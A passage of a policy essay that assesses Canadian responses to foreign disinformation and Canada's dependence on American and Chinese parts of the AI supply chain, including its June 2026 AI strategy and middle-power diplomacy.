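Momani and Ghai-Bajaj want Canada to invest in technology that detects disinformation and anticipates new threats. Livernoche and colleagues showed that software can already find most AI-generated images, but nearly half of the images they flagged were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. Such a detector would not flag the real photograph in the Epstein story, so a useful tool would also have to track claims and networks of accounts. McQuinn's team has built an AI system called CIPHER to counter disinformation in Canada. The University of Regina (2026) presents it as a response to foreign campaigns that use fabricated news, manipulated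 videos and fake accounts.

The evidence for their call for research partnerships is stronger. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, which received some government money, combined surveys, social media data and tips from the public, and was able to tell Canadians during the campaign which stories were fake. Its main problem was that the platforms refused to share enough data. The researchers believe they missed a good deal of inauthentic activity.

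The authors also want to strengthen the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, which Canada has led since 2018. Its members share information about foreign interference, and its Canadian unit studies publicly available material. DFRLab reports that in March 2025 the unit attributed a campaign against Canadian politicians to China "with high confidence". Amandé and Yllescas, two master's students, are more critical of the mechanism and say it failed to give effective warnings at crucial times in past elections. They propose that it keep low-confidence findings internal and publish high-confidence ones, with the evidence, after a non-partisan body has checked them.

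A case from 2025 shows why the check would help. A separate federal task force warned that a WeChat channel with links to the Chinese Communist Party was trying to influence Chinese Canadians. Opponents of the Liberals took this as proof that Beijing supported Carney. When the Media Ecosystem Observatory read the channel's 93 posts from March, it found four about Canada, with no clear disinformation and no unusual level of engagement. By publishing a warning without showing that the channel had much effect, the task force gave the parties something new to fight about, even though it may well have been right about who ran the channel. Such fights raise doubt about the election, which is what a hostile state wants.

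For the longer term, the authors recommend teaching children from primary school to recognise disinformation, as Finland does, though they give no results from Finland. They also want to support community organisations that already correct falsehoods in their own languages, because these organisations can reach people who don't trust the government. In the DISR Research Group's *How People Respond to Disinformation in Chat Apps*, most respondents ignored false content or did nothing, but those who did respond to it tended to disagree with it.

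It is unclear whether such programmes change what people believe. *Building Democratic Resilience to Foreign Disinformation in Canada* (2024), the Dais think tank's report on workshops that Momani and Ghai-Bajaj attended, recommends evaluating the groups that receive federal money for this work. The same federal programme funds Momani's research on chat apps and a multilingual toolkit that her group is developing, so an outside evaluation of these projects would be especially useful.

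The hardest choice is how to handle private messages. To find the ballot video in an encrypted group, a company would have to scan messages on people's phones before they were sent, or someone in the group would have to report it. Scanning would find more but would also expose everyone's conversations, including those of people who left countries where the state reads their messages. Momani and Ghai-Bajaj say that remedies must respect civil liberties, and the DISR Research Group's *Our Research* describes community strategies that avoid "technical censorship or surveillance". Without such scanning, officials will never see much of what circulates. A public tip line can help a little, and the one that the Media Ecosystem Observatory ran received over 238 reports, but people only report what they already suspect.

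Three students in Momani's project on AI and warfare went much further. In *Information Warfare in Canada*, Vysochanskyy, Padalko and Ollila (2023) wrote about AI-backed disinformation on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They expected language models to produce false messages and fake profiles in large numbers, and wanted Canada to use AI to track and label Russian propaganda. They also proposed criminal penalties for false or misleading content that endangers national security, and censorship of media with Russian owners or ties.

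The students admit that several of their proposals could limit free speech and invite misuse of power. Their list of hostile narratives illustrates the risk because it includes "peace at any cost", the idea that Ukraine should give up territory to end the suffering. Russian propagandists promote this idea, but it is also a policy opinion that a Canadian can hold without having been deceived.

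## The AI supply chain, great-power rivalry and Canada

On 10 June 2026, Momani spoke at "The Fog of War: Geopolitics, AI, and Global Power", an online event for executives run by WatSPEED, the University of Waterloo's professional education arm. The other speakers were Samantha Bradshaw, who directs a centre on security and technology at American University in Washington, and Sarah Shoker of the University of California, Berkeley, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team (WatSPEED, *The Fog of War*, 2026).

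Only registrants received the recording. WatSPEED's public summary quotes one sentence from Momani: "The interdependency of this model, of the AI stack, is unravelling before our eyes." WatSPEED also reports that she urged leaders to consider AI's influence on economic competitiveness, national security and global power, not only the technology.

Bradshaw said that people should not talk about AI as one thing, because it is a stack of layers and geopolitics affects every one of them. "Tech policy now is everything policy," she said, including trade, energy and education. Shoker, drawing on Ukraine and other conflicts, said that people are using AI before anyone has had a chance to set rules for it.

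WatSPEED also recommends Momani's recent analysis of AI and geopolitics in The Globe and Mail. But the list of her articles in the University of Waterloo's *Op-eds* ends in October 2024. No column or CIGI commentary by her from 2025 or 2026 was found on chips, US-China rivalry, Gulf investment in AI, or Canada's part in AI governance at the G7, the UN and NATO. Her interest in the subject predates the webinar, though. Her CV lists a 2019 article for the Brookings Doha Center whose title calls Chinese investments in digital infrastructure "a cause for concern", a 2020 CIGI article on supply chains after COVID-19, and a 2024 chapter on technology and geopolitics with Gitanjali Adlakha.

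### The layers of the stack

The layers of the AI stack are minerals and energy, chips, data centres and cloud services, models, and applications. Suppose a hospital in Ontario uses an AI assistant that listens to appointments and drafts the doctors' notes. The hospital deals with one software company, but the assistant depends on all the other layers too.

Raw materials form the bottom layer of the supply chain, and China dominates the refining of several of them. It produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in power electronics and some chips. In December 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States, and it suspended the ban eleven months later. Electricity is also part of this layer. The Council on Foreign Relations reports severe constraints on building new data centres in the United States, which helps explain why American companies want to build in the Gulf.

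The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Washington has a large say in who may buy them and on what terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US government forced G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to get rid of its Chinese hardware before Microsoft could invest in it in 2024. The Trump administration later revoked the "AI diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to much of the world. It then announced the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Chinese firms have still got around American controls by using shell companies to rent leading American chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia.

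American companies also dominate cloud services. The hospital's notes might be stored in a data centre in Montreal, but if an American company runs it, a US court may still be able to order the company to hand them over under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that covers data such companies hold abroad.

The next layer is the model that turns speech into notes. In 2026 the US government decided that Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, would be too dangerous in the wrong hands and ordered the company to block foreign users, according to Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*. China's strength is in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that one of these, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led a well-known ranking of open-weight models in April 2026.

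China has done well in the Gulf with applications, the part of the AI supply chain that people use directly. Defense One (2025) describes a network of Chinese hardware and software there, from submarine cables to airport immigration kiosks. Gulf rulers like that Beijing does not ask for political reform in return. Canada, by contrast, announced in 2022 that it would ban equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G networks.

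### Depending on both powers

If Momani is right, a country that buys from both the United States and China faces the risk that either can stop selling to it or can sell only on the condition that it drops the other. G42 has already faced such a condition. Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* warns that American export controls could force Gulf states to choose between the two powers.

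But "unravelling" overstates some of what has happened. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States by early 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Those countries have tied themselves more closely to one supplier. Even the United States and China have only partly separated. China's share of revenue at Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing tools, fell in a year from 43 per cent to a still substantial 25 per cent, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy.

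Canada's dependence is more one-sided than the Gulf's, because it relies on American companies for chips, cloud services and the leading models. A single decision in Washington could affect several of these at once. A Chinese ban on exporting a mineral would mostly affect Canada indirectly, through delays and higher prices for finished equipment. Rohozinski argues that the United States is now in a contest over AI with its allies as well as with China. The Mythos order supports him, because an order to block foreign users would presumably cover the Ontario hospital as well as a Chinese laboratory.

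### Canada's June 2026 strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney released Canada's AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, six days before the webinar. An earlier attempt to pass a comprehensive AI law had failed. The strategy combines public investment, narrower legislation, safety institutions and voluntary codes. Its three aims are trust, opportunity and sovereignty. AI sovereignty means a country can use and govern AI without foreign states or suppliers being able to coerce it. To that end, the government plans to invest in domestic computing capacity and Canadian-owned intellectual property.

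The strategy's weak point is enforcement. Just Security's article praises the binding rules for the federal government's own automated decisions, which require officials to assess the likely impact, notify the people affected and give reasons. Private companies face much less regulation. Canada has not named a clear authority to oversee them, and the strategy relies on voluntary compliance, which may not last once it becomes expensive.

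Other critics were harsher. Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer and senior fellow at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, thinks the strategy pays little attention to regulation or human rights and leaves individuals to protect themselves. She called it "a few notches above a coercive vision board", according to Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026). The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Beyond the AI Arms Race* credits the government with connecting AI to online safety, election protection and privacy reform, but says the plan has few tangible steps.

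The criticism closest to Momani's remarks comes from Branka Marijan, who wrote the essay on civilian protection in the 2022 series. In *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, she argues that the government treats AI largely as a domestic economic challenge, while the United States and China build their policies around strategic advantage. Momani gave executives much the same warning about seeing AI too narrowly, but WatSPEED does not report that she applied it to Canada's AI strategy.

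### Whether sovereignty requires ownership

In The Globe and Mail, Vivek Goel, who became president of the University of Waterloo in 2021, argues for building AI in Canada. He says Canada let its vaccine manufacturing decline and was unprepared when the pandemic came. He fears the same will happen with AI, even though decades of federal research money supported several of the field's founders and the Canadian-founded company Cohere competes internationally.

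If a Canadian company with no American ties owned and ran the data centre, the CLOUD Act would be much less of a threat to the hospital, and no foreign head office could switch the service off. But the data centre would still need chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan on machines from the Netherlands. Canada couldn't plausibly afford to own that whole supply chain. Marijan says that no middle power achieves technological sovereignty alone.

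Having data centres at home is not enough either. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, opposes a proposal to move AI work out of the Gulf to safer places. Canada is in much less danger of missile attack, but fires and power failures also destroy data. A backup in a friendly country may protect the hospital better than a second Canadian site on the same power grid.

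Some cut-offs would do harm sooner than others. If Washington blocked the model, the hospital's assistant could stop working the same day. If an American cloud company withdrew, the hospital could lose its notes as well. A ban on chip sales would take longer to do harm because the chips already in Canada would run for years, although Canada could not easily add more.

The case for ownership is therefore strongest for a reserve of Canadian-controlled computing large enough to keep hospitals and other essential services going, with a downloaded model ready to use. Nobody can remotely withdraw a model that is already on a hospital's own machines. The reserve would cost far less than a full national copy of the American cloud, but the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones. A hospital could use one without sending any data to China, but someone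 would have to test it for hidden flaws, and Moonshot or its competitors could stop releasing new versions.

Greater independence can also make it harder to work with allies. Marijan warns that if each country develops its own models and standards, allied forces' systems may no longer work together. She would rather Canada share computing, research and standards with its partners. The strategy proposes to do this through the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a new partnership with Germany that Canada wants to extend to like-minded countries in Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Gulf. Marijan likes the idea but thinks the government has not worked out how to carry it out.

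An alliance spreads the risk but does not remove it. Germany also buys American chips, so a broad American export ban could affect every member at once. A Gulf partner that had accepted American conditions on its hardware might have to ask Washington before sharing it.

### Making rules without leading in AI

Marijan accepts that Canada cannot match the United States or China in scale, but thinks it can lead through diplomacy, coalitions and practical rules that reduce risk. To do so, it would need an AI foreign policy that covers export controls, access to computing and military uses, and defines what "Canadian values" require when they cost money. She also wants Canada to talk to states that do not share those values, as rivals did during the Cold War.

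*Why Canada must invest in tech and diplomacy*, from her own organisation, Project Ploughshares, similarly argues that a mid-sized power cannot rely on its weight and needs diplomats who understand technology policy well. This is plausible for technical standards, where a small delegation that knows the subject can write much of the text. It is less convincing when a large power understands a proposal but doesn't want it.

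A paper from the Foundation for American Innovation is more pessimistic about middle powers' influence. It argues that they do not control whether or how AI gets built, and can now compete only in adapting it well to their own governments and economies. Just Security's article recommends Canada's approach to other states, but it also concedes that middle powers have little control over the danger from AI more capable than humans.

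A government usually needs a large market to make rules that others follow, as the European Union does. Companies often apply EU standards worldwide because the market is too big to leave and running a separate system for it would be harder. Canada has less than a tenth of the EU's population, so a company that disliked a Canadian rule could more easily stay away. Even the EU has begun to soften and delay parts of its AI Act under pressure over the harm to innovation.

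Japan is a more encouraging example for Ottawa. It did not lead in building advanced models, but in 2023 it used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The United States endorsed the code, which was much easier to do because it was voluntary.

Since then American support for common rules has weakened. Policy Magazine's *Canada's AI Future in a Whirlwind of Change*, from January 2026, describes Canada's position as awkward because the UN had finally built structures for governing AI just as the United States was turning inward. Canadian governments had long assumed that they could support international rules and still manage relations with Washington. On AI they may now have to annoy either Washington or the supporters of those rules. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have already shown that a large majority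 of states cannot bind the ones that matter most.

A middle power's chances of shaping AI rules depend on what the rules are for. Canada has little hope of limiting how American or Chinese companies train their most powerful models. It has a much better chance with rules about how governments buy and use AI, because each government can apply those at home without anyone else's consent. Canada could offer its existing requirements for automated decisions as an example. The Sovereign Technology Alliance could also require companies to accept independent testing before they use its shared computers. That would give its members some leverage over private developers, provided the computers were good enough to attract them.
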